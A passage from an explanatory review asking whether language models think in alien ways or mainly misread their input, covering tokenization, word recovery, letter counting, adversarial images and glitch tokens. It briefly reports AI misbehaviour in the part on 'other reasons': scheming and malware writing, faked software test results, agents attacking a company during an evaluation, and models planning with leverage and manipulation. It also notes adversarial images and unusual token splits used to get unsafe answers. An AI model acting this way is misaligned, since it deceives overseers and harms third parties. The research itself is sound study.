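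The researchers counted a complete success only if the model named the new object, confirmed it was present and denied the original object was there. The model did all three for 38.2% of the 469 pairs of pictures, and at least said the new object was present for 80.6%. With videos, changes of a single brightness step produced a complete replacement in 35.9% of cases. The researchers had full access to the model's inner workings and didn't require the altered pictures to survive compression or fool other models. The figures therefore show that misleading pictures are very close to ordinary ones, but not how often a user would encounter one.

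The model's errors are oddly sensible. In one example, the original picture showed a dog on sunlit stone steps, the other showed a tabby cat, and the model described the cat lying on the steps. Zhang and colleagues call this "semantic fusion" and say the language model turns contradictory visual signals into a coherent story.

The peripheral view explains this well. The alterations changed what the vision component passed to the language model, which then described a cat as a person who saw one might. Defenders of the alien-cognition view can reply that a person who got such conflicting signals might notice something was wrong. But people also fill in speech sounds hidden by a cough, so a smooth reconstruction isn't distinctively inhuman.

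Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that multimodal models became substantially more robust when their vision component was replaced with one that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text. The replacement also reduced toxic output in response to images designed to provoke it. Both results would be expected if much of the fault lies in perception, at least for images.

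### Text that models read and people can't

One experiment on language models closely resembles the one on mislabelled pictures. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a computer search to rewrite ordinary sentences as strings that look like gibberish to people but that models can translate back. One sentence was about a girl who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one with fourteen. The rewritten version kept the numbers and the word "starfish" but scattered them among stray symbols, bits of code and phrases such as "algebra dinner!".

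The researchers then asked questions about the rewritten passages. The factual questions were about invented entities, so the models couldn't have known the answers already. The researchers had used two small models to search for the strings, but the strings also worked on other models. GPT-4o answered 88% of simple factual questions correctly from the rewritten passages, compared with 98% from the normal text. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 95% to 53%.

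The finding supports the alien-cognition view in one respect, because several models could interpret text that is nearly unreadable to people. But Duan and colleagues found that the models did this by ignoring irrelevant tokens and inferring the meaning from the remaining words, as a patient person might with a garbled telegram. The comparison condition supports this explanation. When the researchers only shuffled the words of the original and inserted special characters, GPT-4o still answered 61% of the factual questions and 25% of the arithmetic problems. The search improved on these results a good deal, so keywords explain much of the finding but not all of it.

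In a further experiment, the researchers took 1,000 instructions paired with good answers, rewrote only the instructions as gibberish strings of this kind, and trained models on the pairs. These models did about as well on a standard test of following instructions as models trained on the normal versions. As with the altered pictures, the networks learned something useful from training data that looked like nonsense to people. However, they could have learned much of it from the answers, which were still in normal language.

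### Other reasons for calling models alien

Many people call language models alien for reasons unrelated to input-level quirks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* As in the bird classifier argument, they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger motives would both be helpful in typical situations, so telling them apart requires looking at edge cases.

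But their edge cases are mostly examples of bad conduct. They include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted to write self-spreading malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking the results of software tests, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a glitch token and sentences without punctuation only briefly, when they refer readers to the book. In most of the edge cases, the model could read its input but responded badly to it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that models recognize, when asked, that encouraging psychosis is harmful. If so, the models have something like the human concept of harm, and the open question is what determines how they act.

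Bad conduct isn't clearly alien, either. In *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, a forum thread named after H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, a user asks for evidence that models reason in a fundamentally different way from people. When another user mentions the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the questioner replies that being manipulative, silly or nasty is "pretty human". One could say the same of blackmail and cheating on tests.

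Another suggestion in the thread is to study the pattern of errors. A person who can add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit ones, while language models at the time failed in ways that didn't match any stage of human learning. One user blamed tokenization for much of this. The first user agreed that it contributed but said the method of addition was still "very inhuman". Both could be right, because poor input might cause a network to learn a strange method. The argument for an alien way of thinking is most convincing where the strange method remains after the input has improved.

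Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different reason for the label "alien" in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalizes from them as a person would. He adds that researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the systems but can't fully describe what the whole is doing. The essay doesn't mention tokens, spelling or adversarial images.

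Pachocki's main concern is how values carry over to new situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. Pachocki treats this as a failure of generalization. It is more worrying than miscounting letters, and better spelling wouldn't have prevented it. His argument would hold even if the peripheral view were entirely right about input-level quirks.

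*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can correctly answer "keystone" questions, which would normally establish that a person understands a concept, without understanding the concept themselves. This supports Krueger's point about the bar exam more directly than adversarial images do, because the models fail to use a concept properly even when no one has altered the input. It leaves open whether the model has an alien concept or just a patchy version of the human one.

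### What the alien-cognition view predicts

The alien-cognition view makes different predictions from the peripheral view on each of the four points in dispute.

1. Unusual cuts leave lasting traces. The differences that the peripheral view expects to fade within the first layers should last and affect how the model uses the word. Early and complete recovery would count against the alien-cognition view without refuting it, since a network could bring every version of "bird" to the same internal category and still draw that category's boundary in a strange place.

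2. A new front end moves the failures elsewhere. A model that reads characters may count letters well, but it should have odd inputs of its own, just as image classifiers do even though they receive every pixel. This prediction is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the new failures yet. A fairer test is whether the remaining errors become rarer and more like human errors as the input improves. Malik's results and those of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that they can for images, but only after training designed to produce that effect.

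3. Moral judgments shift with the surface. If a model's moral categories depend on features that people would consider irrelevant, a new line break or answer label should sometimes change its verdict, even when it can explain the moral issues well. The shifts should also follow a pattern, with the same change pushing many different cases in the same direction, and perhaps doing so in several models. Verdicts that merely flip at random in close cases would suggest an unreliable judge, which is a different fault from following an alien rule.

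4. Training on surface patterns can alter values. This could happen if form and values share the same internal features. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that training data can teach a network something that people looking at the data would never suspect. It doesn't show that this happens with values, and a developer would have to rule out hidden moral content in the training text before blaming its form. If moral answers stayed the same through many different trainings of this kind, the claim that models mix up form and values would be hard to maintain.

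## Whether models rebuild the same words and concepts from differently cut text

The two views disagree first about whether the network quickly rebuilds a familiar word from unfamiliar pieces. Researchers can test this on models with public weights by bypassing the tokenizer and feeding the network text split into tokens in any valid way.

### How much performance survives a different cut

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters on text that was cut into tokens differently from normal. In one test, a program split the normal tokens at random into smaller ones from the model's vocabulary. In another, it cut everything into single characters. The models got no extra training for this. They answered questions from 20 benchmarks, including school science, trivia and mathematics.

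| Model | Score kept with random cuts | Score kept letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how much ability the models kept, because guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text came letter by letter. It kept 43% of its score but was only about 11 points better than guessing. Qwen lost 3.6 points on the same questions.

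The models that scored best on normal text also handled fragmented text best, and cutting the text into smaller pieces generally lowered scores more. The models handled fragmented text better when they could write out an answer than when they had to pick an option. They wrote their answers in normal tokens even when the question was fragmented, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this gave them some normal text to continue from.

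Splitting text differently sometimes improved the model's performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Its accuracy at choosing the right description of a program rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when they fed it the code one character at a time. In both cases, the usual tokenization had partly hidden an ability the model already had, as the peripheral view predicts.

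### Recognizing a word but taking it for a misspelling

Developers train chat models in two main stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text, and the second trains that model on instructions paired with good responses. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models questions cut into letters, the replies were garbled. One question mentioned hosting guests and asked for a recipe. The answer began "I aam glade tio hear" and soon started repeating itself, but it was still on topic, since it mentioned having guests at home.

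The researchers suspected that the base model understood oddly cut words but took them for misspellings, then carried on in the same style. To test this, they asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 to repeat an oddly cut word and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat model 92.0%. They then showed each model a real misspelling and an oddly cut but correctly spelled version of the same word, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

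So the chat model answers fluently while still treating the question as badly spelled. Further experiments on a smaller Llama model suggest how. After that model was trained on instructions and responses, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the special chat markers. When the researchers removed every marker between instruction and response, the figure fell to 7%. The model needed a clear sign that the reply was a separate text and didn't have to match the question's style.

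The unusual cut therefore still affects the output, which is inconsistent with the simplest form of the peripheral view. But the model responds as if the words were misspelled, and it mostly recovers their meaning. A person reading a carelessly typed letter also notices the errors and follows the content, but would see that "c a t" contains no error.

Understanding the words also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as usual. Zheng and colleagues cite a finding by Geh and others that attackers can get unsafe answers from models by cutting the text in unusual ways. The user's words stay the same, so training against unsafe answers evidently doesn't carry over to every way of cutting a request.

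### Finding the word inside the network

A model could answer a question in fragments by rebuilding the words or by reasoning over the letters directly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked in the hidden states for the missing words. They took the hidden state at every letter, compared it with each row of the model's embedding table, and kept the five tokens that matched best. They then pooled these lists and checked how many of the text's normal tokens were in the pool. The recovery score at a layer is

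*R* = |*T* ∩ *P*| ÷ |*T*|

where *T* is the set of different tokens in the normal cut, *P* is the pool at that layer, and the bars mean "the number of tokens in". Take the question "What is natural gas?", which normally has five tokens: "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and the question mark. If the pool at some layer contains all of them except "natural", then *R* is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. (The question mark is the same token in both cuts, so finding it takes no rebuilding.)

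This measure is generous because a word counts even if it appears at the letters of a different word. When a word counted only if it appeared at its own letters, the scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern. Results were also similar when the researchers split words at random into larger fragments.

The table shows the results on ARC-Easy, with each model's highest recovery score at any layer.

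| Model | Normal accuracy | Points lost letter by letter | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 69.9 |

All three models rebuilt at least half the words, but the share a model rebuilt doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses on differently cut text. Qwen rebuilt the fewest words and lost the least accuracy, while Llama rebuilt more than Qwen and lost fifteen times as many points. Mistral-7B, another model tested, had a recovery pattern broadly like Qwen's and lost 58.4 points.

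Within a model family, the relationship is much more regular. Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and the larger ones recovered more words in their early layers. Gemma models showed the same trend. Yang and colleagues couldn't attribute the differences between families to any single design feature. The largest model they tested had nine billion parameters, so it is only a reasonable guess that the much larger models in current chatbots lose even less.

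Qwen's low score has at least two possible explanations, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. The network may rebuild words in a form that doesn't resemble the rows of its embedding table, so the method misses them. Or it may answer without rebuilding many of them, perhaps by relying on the ones it does recover. Its score was 0.86 for two-letter tokens but only 0.39 for tokens of five letters or more, which often carry the content of a question. If the network answers without rebuilding those longer tokens, it uses a less humanlike process.

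### Removing the word

A word that researchers can find in the hidden states might still be a by-product that the network never uses. To check, Yang and colleagues removed it. Each token has a list of numbers, *w*, in the table that the network uses to score possible next tokens, and this list can serve as the word's direction among the hidden states. At every letter of the word, the researchers replaced the hidden state *h* with

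*h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

The product *h* · *w* measures how far *h* points in the word's direction. If *w* has length 1, the subtraction removes exactly the part of *h* in that direction. The researchers did this from a chosen layer through the last.

Accuracy fell sharply when removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started later, apparently because the network had already used the word. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them there greatly reduced accuracy. Many more became recoverable in the middle and later layers, where removing them made little difference. Llama's score of 69.9 therefore comes largely from words that become recoverable too late to help, which explains part of the mismatch in the table but not Qwen's result.

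An early start also changes more layers, so comparing early and late starts can't fully separate the effects of losing the word from those of general damage to the network.

In a more specific experiment, the researchers set the attention scores between letters of the same word to minus infinity, which stops information from passing between them. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. Accuracy also fell much more when the block started in an early layer and continued onward than when it covered only later layers.

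In one example, the researchers entered "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and blocked the exchange of information only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, followed by Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. The model still predicted cities, usually capitals, but it had mostly lost the information about which country the question named.

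Before the blocking, the ten most likely continuations also included the Spanish "París" and the Chinese name for the city, though with tiny probabilities. One would expect this if the network had identified the city itself and was selecting one of its names, but a single prompt is weak evidence for that.

### How two pieces become one word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the rebuilding step by step, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They split words that normally form a single token into two pieces, then compared hidden states near the end of the network, matching the one at the second piece against the one for the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

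Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gave a similarity of 0.91, so the network rebuilt the word well. Splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gave only 0.48. Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the piece before it. The researchers copied the output of one early attention step from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over thousands of such pairs, this single change closed an average of 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the word from the other run.

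They then used pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" split into "fo" and "lder" (0.94) and "food" split into "fo" and "od" (0.51). Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the next step, which transforms each position on its own, closed 53%. Attention therefore carries some information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the next step combines the two pieces into a word.

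The same attention step passes information between ordinary words, as in "the cat", but copying it there closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The researchers found the two-part process in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Longer words took more layers to complete; in Llama 2, words in two pieces were mostly complete by layer 2 and words in six pieces by layer 6. This timing fits the peripheral view well.

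### What the model loses when rebuilding fails

Models often fail to rebuild a word that has been cut differently, and the result depends heavily on the exact cut. The next table shows the continuations to which Llama 2 gave the highest probability for two words, each split in two ways.

| Input | Similarity to intact word | Likeliest continuations |
|---|---|---|
| median | – | household, income, sal |
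| med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |
| shown | – | in, on, below |
| sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |

When "median" was split into "media" and "n", the network was about to write "nation", and when "shown" was split into "show" and "n", it was about to write "nights". In both cases it treated the last letter as the start of a new word. Across all the words, the best-rebuilt fifth of the splits led to the same next token as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst-rebuilt fifth.

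These failures persist almost to the last layer and change what the model writes, so the effects of unusual cuts don't always disappear early. But the failures look more like misreadings than strange concepts. Someone who sees "media" at the end of one line and "n" at the start of the next might also expect a new word, even if they have a normal concept of a median.

The failures are also determined early. Given one successful and one failed split, a simple classifier using only layer 2 correctly identified the failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences. We would expect this if a front end sometimes passed the wrong word to the rest of the network, which then worked with what it received.

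Llama 2's tokenizer doesn't normally produce any of these splits. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they couldn't test rare words, technical terms and names that the tokenizer always splits. Rebuilding probably matters most for those words. A split word might also work properly in a form unlike the intact one, and the measure would count that as a failure.

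### When the normal cut affects the meaning

Haslett avoided artificial splits by using Chinese characters. Many characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at the meaning, as the "grass" radical does in the character for "tea". Computers give characters with the same radical nearby codes, so they often begin with the same bytes and therefore the same token. But the match is imperfect, and in GPT-4o the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" begin with the same token, although one contains the "horse" radical and the other the "bone" radical.

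Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 to rate how similar pairs of characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. A shared first token raised the rating by about 0.6 points for GPT-4, 0.3 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama 3. The analysis controlled for whether the characters shared a radical and how similarly people use them in text. Haslett also tested words in 12 European languages, and mismatches between tokens and suffixes distorted how all three models grouped the words.

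This is better evidence for the alien-cognition view than the artificial splits are, because the tokenizer was working normally and an irrelevant feature of the input still affected judgments of meaning. If the network had fully rebuilt each character and then used only its meaning, a shared token shouldn't have affected those judgments.

However, the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 mainly split rarer characters, whose meanings the models have had less chance to learn from context. People also guess at unfamiliar words from their parts. A reader who has never seen "misgovern" can work it out from "govern", and radicals influence how people process Chinese characters. The models seem to make the same kind of inference as people do, but from the wrong parts, which can leave them with a slightly wrong idea of what a rare word means.

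### Replacing the tokenizer after training

If perception and thought are separable in a language model, a developer should be able to replace a trained model's tokenizer and keep the rest. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, did almost exactly this with Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Bolmo receives text as bytes. A small new network reads them and decides where to divide them into groups. The groups then pass through the large stack of layers from Olmo 3, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. Training had two stages:

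1. The researchers froze the Olmo 3 layers and trained only the new parts. They adjusted the new front end until the hidden states after the first four layers closely matched the ones that normal tokens produced.
2. They trained the whole model together on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical training run, so that the old layers could learn to use the extra detail.

In the first stage, matching the hidden states after four layers worked much better than matching the embeddings. This makes sense if the early layers help interpret the text, because inputs with similar embeddings can still produce different hidden states a few layers later.

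| Kind of test | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 70.9 | 72.4 |

Bolmo kept most of Olmo 3's abilities and became much better with characters. The researchers attribute most of the losses to the additional training, which also affected an ordinary Olmo 3. Some spelling exercises in the training text helped with the character tests, but Bolmo still did better than an Olmo 3 trained further on the same text.

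A follow-up experiment gives clearer evidence of separability. Ai2 had already trained a version of Olmo 3 to follow instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues calculated how that training had changed each weight in the main layers, then added the same changes to Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the Olmo 3 version. A skill learned by a network that reads tokens therefore worked in one that reads bytes. The researchers found that such transfers usually succeed, especially in larger models.

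The new front end, though, learned to place its boundaries where the old tokenizer would have put them, and it still uses Olmo 3's token embeddings alongside the bytes. The scores in the table also come from after the second training stage, which adjusted every layer. Most importantly, Olmo 3 had already formed its concepts while reading tokens. Bolmo therefore shows that a network can keep its abilities after its tokenizer is removed, but not that it would have formed the same concepts without one.

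### Whether the recovered concepts are human ones

When a network rebuilds "France" from six letters, it reaches a state like the one the normal token produces. But both states could differ from a person's idea of France in the same way, so the recovery experiments, which compare the network only with itself, can't show that its concepts are human.

Psychologists have long compared concepts by looking at categories and typicality. People count both robins and penguins as birds but consider robins more typical. A model might sort every animal correctly and still differ from people in which birds it rates as typical.

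*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how models and people organize meanings by looking at the tradeoff between compression and preserving meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which saves effort and keeps what is likely to matter later. A system that compressed more might lose "scary", while one that compressed less might keep the colour of the coat. The researchers warn that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning, and they don't claim that models and people are equivalent. Even a close match on these measures therefore wouldn't establish whether a model uses a concept as people do.

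### A workspace made of words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for concepts by their role in a model's reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialized processes, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" from which many of those processes can read. The researchers asked whether something in a model plays a role similar to this workspace's, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

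Their method finds what a hidden state would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the hidden state at one position, *h*, would change the final hidden state at that position and the ones after it, *h*_final. They averaged the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final ÷ ∂*h*

Multiplying a hidden state by *J* and scoring the result against the model's vocabulary gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the state generally makes the model likely to say, regardless of what the current text calls for.

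The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists as it counted. In other cases, the lists showed that the model had recognized a bug in code or identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

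The lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and became predictions of the next token in the last few. Meaningful content therefore appears after the early layers, where other models rebuild words. The findings suggest that the network first rebuilds words, then reasons with concepts, and finally produces its output. This is close to what the peripheral view requires, although the experiments on rebuilding words used different and much smaller models.

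The workspace can also affect conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. The model's representation of honesty therefore guided its behaviour in some of the ways a person's concept of honesty does. In safety tests, the researchers also found "leverage" and "manipulation" in the workspace while a model was considering its options, so a model can evidently have recognizable concepts of bad conduct and use them to plan it.

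In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work. They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. The report acknowledges large differences between the model and the brain. One difference, that the model has no obviously separate input processors, bears directly on the peripheral view.

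The main difficulty in using the method to test for human concepts is that it describes everything in words. In its basic form, it can detect only concepts that match a single token in the vocabulary. If a model had a concept that people have no word for, the method would miss it or list the nearest human words instead. Most of what the model represents also lies outside the workspace. And a familiar label is weak evidence of a concept's boundaries, because a representation that makes the model say "honest" might also be active in cases that people would call dishonest.

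### An experiment that could settle the point

For a decisive test, researchers would train two networks of the same design from scratch on the same text, one with a normal tokenizer and one on bytes, without teaching the second to imitate the first one's tokens. They would then ask both networks and a large group of people about typical and borderline cases, such as whether a penguin is a good example of a bird or whether a misleading but true statement is a lie. Because people disagree about such cases, the standard would be whether each network matched people about as well as they match one another.

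If both networks met that standard, and their answers stayed the same however the researchers cut the questions into tokens, the peripheral view would be right about concepts. If the networks disagreed with each other along token boundaries, as in Haslett's ratings, then tokenization would shape the concepts themselves. If the networks agreed with each other but differed from people on the same questions, their concepts would be alien for reasons unrelated to tokens, and researchers would need to look for those reasons somewhere other than the quirks.

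## What causes miscounted letters, glitch tokens and similar errors

The form of a text can cause errors other than badly rebuilt words. Four other well-known failures are miscounted letters, erratic responses to certain rare tokens, failed attempts to produce a seahorse emoji, and the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The evidence that the tokenizer causes these failures is much stronger for some than for others, though people often blame it for all four.

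### Letter counting: the case against the tokenizer

Cosma and colleagues attribute miscounted letters directly to tokenization, although none of their 19 editing tasks involves counting. At most, the tasks test whether a model can identify the letters in its tokens. Counting letters requires that ability, but a model could have it and still count badly.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adding a small module that reads the letters of each token and passes them to the main network. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, their smallest ordinary model hadn't acquired the letter skills after 750,000 training steps, while the version with the module began to show them after 77,000. An ordinary model fifteen times larger needed 81,000 steps, so extra size can make up for lacking direct access to the letters.

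The number of steps an ordinary model needed grew roughly in proportion to

√(*V* × *K*)

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *K* is the number of letters in each token. A vocabulary four times as large would therefore double the training needed. Earlier researchers had found the same kind of pattern when networks learned which properties belong to which concepts. Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning a token's letters is no different in kind from learning other facts about it. This fits awkwardly with the comparison to colour blindness, because the model is recalling facts about letters, not seeing them dimly.

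### Giving the model the letters

If models miscounted letters only because tokenization hides them, showing the models the letters should fix the errors. Xu and Ma (2024) tested this in *LLM The Genius Paradox* with nine chat models and 500 English words. When asked how often a given letter appears in a word, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time. The eight smaller, open-weight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

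Those scores are worse than they look, because "one" was the correct answer for at least 78% of the words. The letter to be counted always appeared at least once, and 1.22 times on average. Always answering "one" would have scored higher than any of the eight smaller models did. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable", which has one.

The researchers then bypassed the tokenizer for the word, feeding it to the network as single letters and leaving the rest of the question in normal tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these changes helped every model.

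A transcript in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) shows the same thing on a small scale. A model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, said it saw one R, and then answered two. Both counts were wrong, even though the letters were in its own output.

These results don't rule out the tokenizer as a partial cause, since a network trained on tokens has had little practice with single letters. Xu and Ma reply that models have no trouble with letters. When the researchers spelled out whole film reviews letter by letter, the models judged whether each review was positive with only a small loss of accuracy. But the experiments on word recovery suggest that a network can rebuild the words from their letters, then judge the review using those words rather than the individual letters.

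Xu and Ma also checked a theoretical argument that words with more distinct letters should be harder, but found no such relationship in GPT-4o or Llama 3. Both models did get worse as words grew beyond about ten letters.

### What happens when the model reasons first

The most effective remedy was having the model reason before answering, which required no change to the tokenizer. When Xu and Ma did this with GPT-4o, its accuracy on all four of their word tasks approached 100%. Llama 3 also got "confusable" right after listing the word's letters and going through them.

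Writing out the steps helps because it puts each letter into the text as a separate token and gives the network another pass through its layers for every token. A model that answers immediately has to retrieve the spelling, find the matching letters and add them up before it writes a number. Since supplying the letters alone did little, the extra passes probably account for much of the improvement. The models could count this way but often didn't unless prompted, which is the self-knowledge problem that commenters raised against the peripheral view.

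Models specialized in programming had a similar gap. They solved the counting tasks perfectly when asked to write a short Python program but failed when they answered in words. Extra training on mathematics made no obvious difference.

*StringLLM* (2024) attributes language models' weak performance on strings of characters to tokenization. Yet in its own experiments, further training without a new tokenizer raised three models' scores on string tasks by 39 to 57 points, while their average scores on general tests changed by less than 1.5 points. However, the models answered by writing programs, so they may have learned to solve such problems with code rather than to read letters better.

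Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on one task at a time, using 10,000 examples with the reasoning written out. The table shows the effect of training it to count a given letter.

| Question about a word | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter appear? | 34.6% | 70.4% |
| How many letters does it have? | 74.6% | 64.4% |
| How many different letters does it have? | 57.8% | 35.0% |

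Of the findings on letter counting, this one is the hardest to explain as purely a limit of perception. Better perception would help with all three types of question, as new glasses would help a person. Llama 3 instead seems to have learned a routine for one type that interfered with its answers to the others.

The wording of the question mattered too. Llama 3's accuracy at counting a given letter ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% across six versions of the same question. It did best on the version that began "Can you count", perhaps because those words encouraged it to count step by step. Xu and Ma conclude that phrasing isn't the cause, since no version helped consistently across tasks. But hidden letters can't explain the 33-point difference, because tokenization hid the same letters in every version.

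### Which words cause the mistakes

*CharBench* instead leaves the words unchanged. It sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, asked seven models questions about them, and checked which properties of a word were associated with wrong answers. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a perfect straight line as the property increases, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlations for counting a given letter were as follows.

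| Property of the word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Times the letter appears | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Words with more copies of the letter being counted were harder, while the number of tokens hardly mattered. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in counting. But even the largest of these correlations corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

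The study gives good evidence that the particular way a word is split into tokens matters little for counting, but it can't measure how much tokenization itself impairs counting. Every word in the benchmark reached the models as tokens, so comparing those words wouldn't reveal a handicap that affects all tokenized words equally.

Tokens mattered more when the question was about a letter's position. GPT-4o correctly located a letter's first appearance only 65% of the time, and its accuracy fell as the token containing that letter got longer. This fits the tokenizer explanation well, since a longer token represents more letters with a single number.

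Models miscounted letters in almost entirely different words, but most of them failed many of the same questions about where a letter last appears. If the miscounts came from some alien concept that models share, the models should have miscounted many more of the same words.

### How newer models do

In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got the leading chatbots to make mistakes with slight variations on "strawberry". They collected more responses in January 2026, which they regard as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to that question is now weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

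On *TASE*, a broader test, OpenAI's o3 scored 65.6% overall, compared with 89.2% for people. It came close to human scores when counting whole units of text, but not when counting the parts inside them, such as the letters of a word or the components of a Chinese character. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, and any model that can run a program can avoid the problem.

Letter-counting errors therefore have at least two causes. Tokenization hides the positions of letters and forces the network to memorize spellings. The model also answers without a reliable counting procedure, so it can miscount even when the individual letters are visible. Neither cause suggests that the model has a strange concept of a strawberry.

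### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

Glitch tokens are a clearer case of a fault in the vocabulary. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grouped the tokens of GPT-2 and a related model, GPT-J, by the similarity of their embeddings. Most groups made some sense, but the same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of different groups (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*). These strings were also among the closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

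The pair then asked models to repeat the strings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the post that announced the discovery, reports that GPT-3 models evaded the request, answered with unrelated words or insulted Watkins. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, as the word "distribute". Many of the tokens also made OpenAI's models give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer responded in these ways, apparently because OpenAI had patched it, but some older models still did.

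A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards in successive posts. Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings into tokens, so a username that appears thousands of times can become one. If developers then leave such pages out of the text they use to train the network, the token still exists but hardly ever appears in training.

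### Why an untrained token causes trouble

Training handles a token differently as input and as output. The network uses a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input. If it never appears there, the embedding gets no training signal and stays close to its random starting values.

On the way out, the network scores every token at every step. For each token, the gradient of the error with respect to the score is

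*p* − *y*

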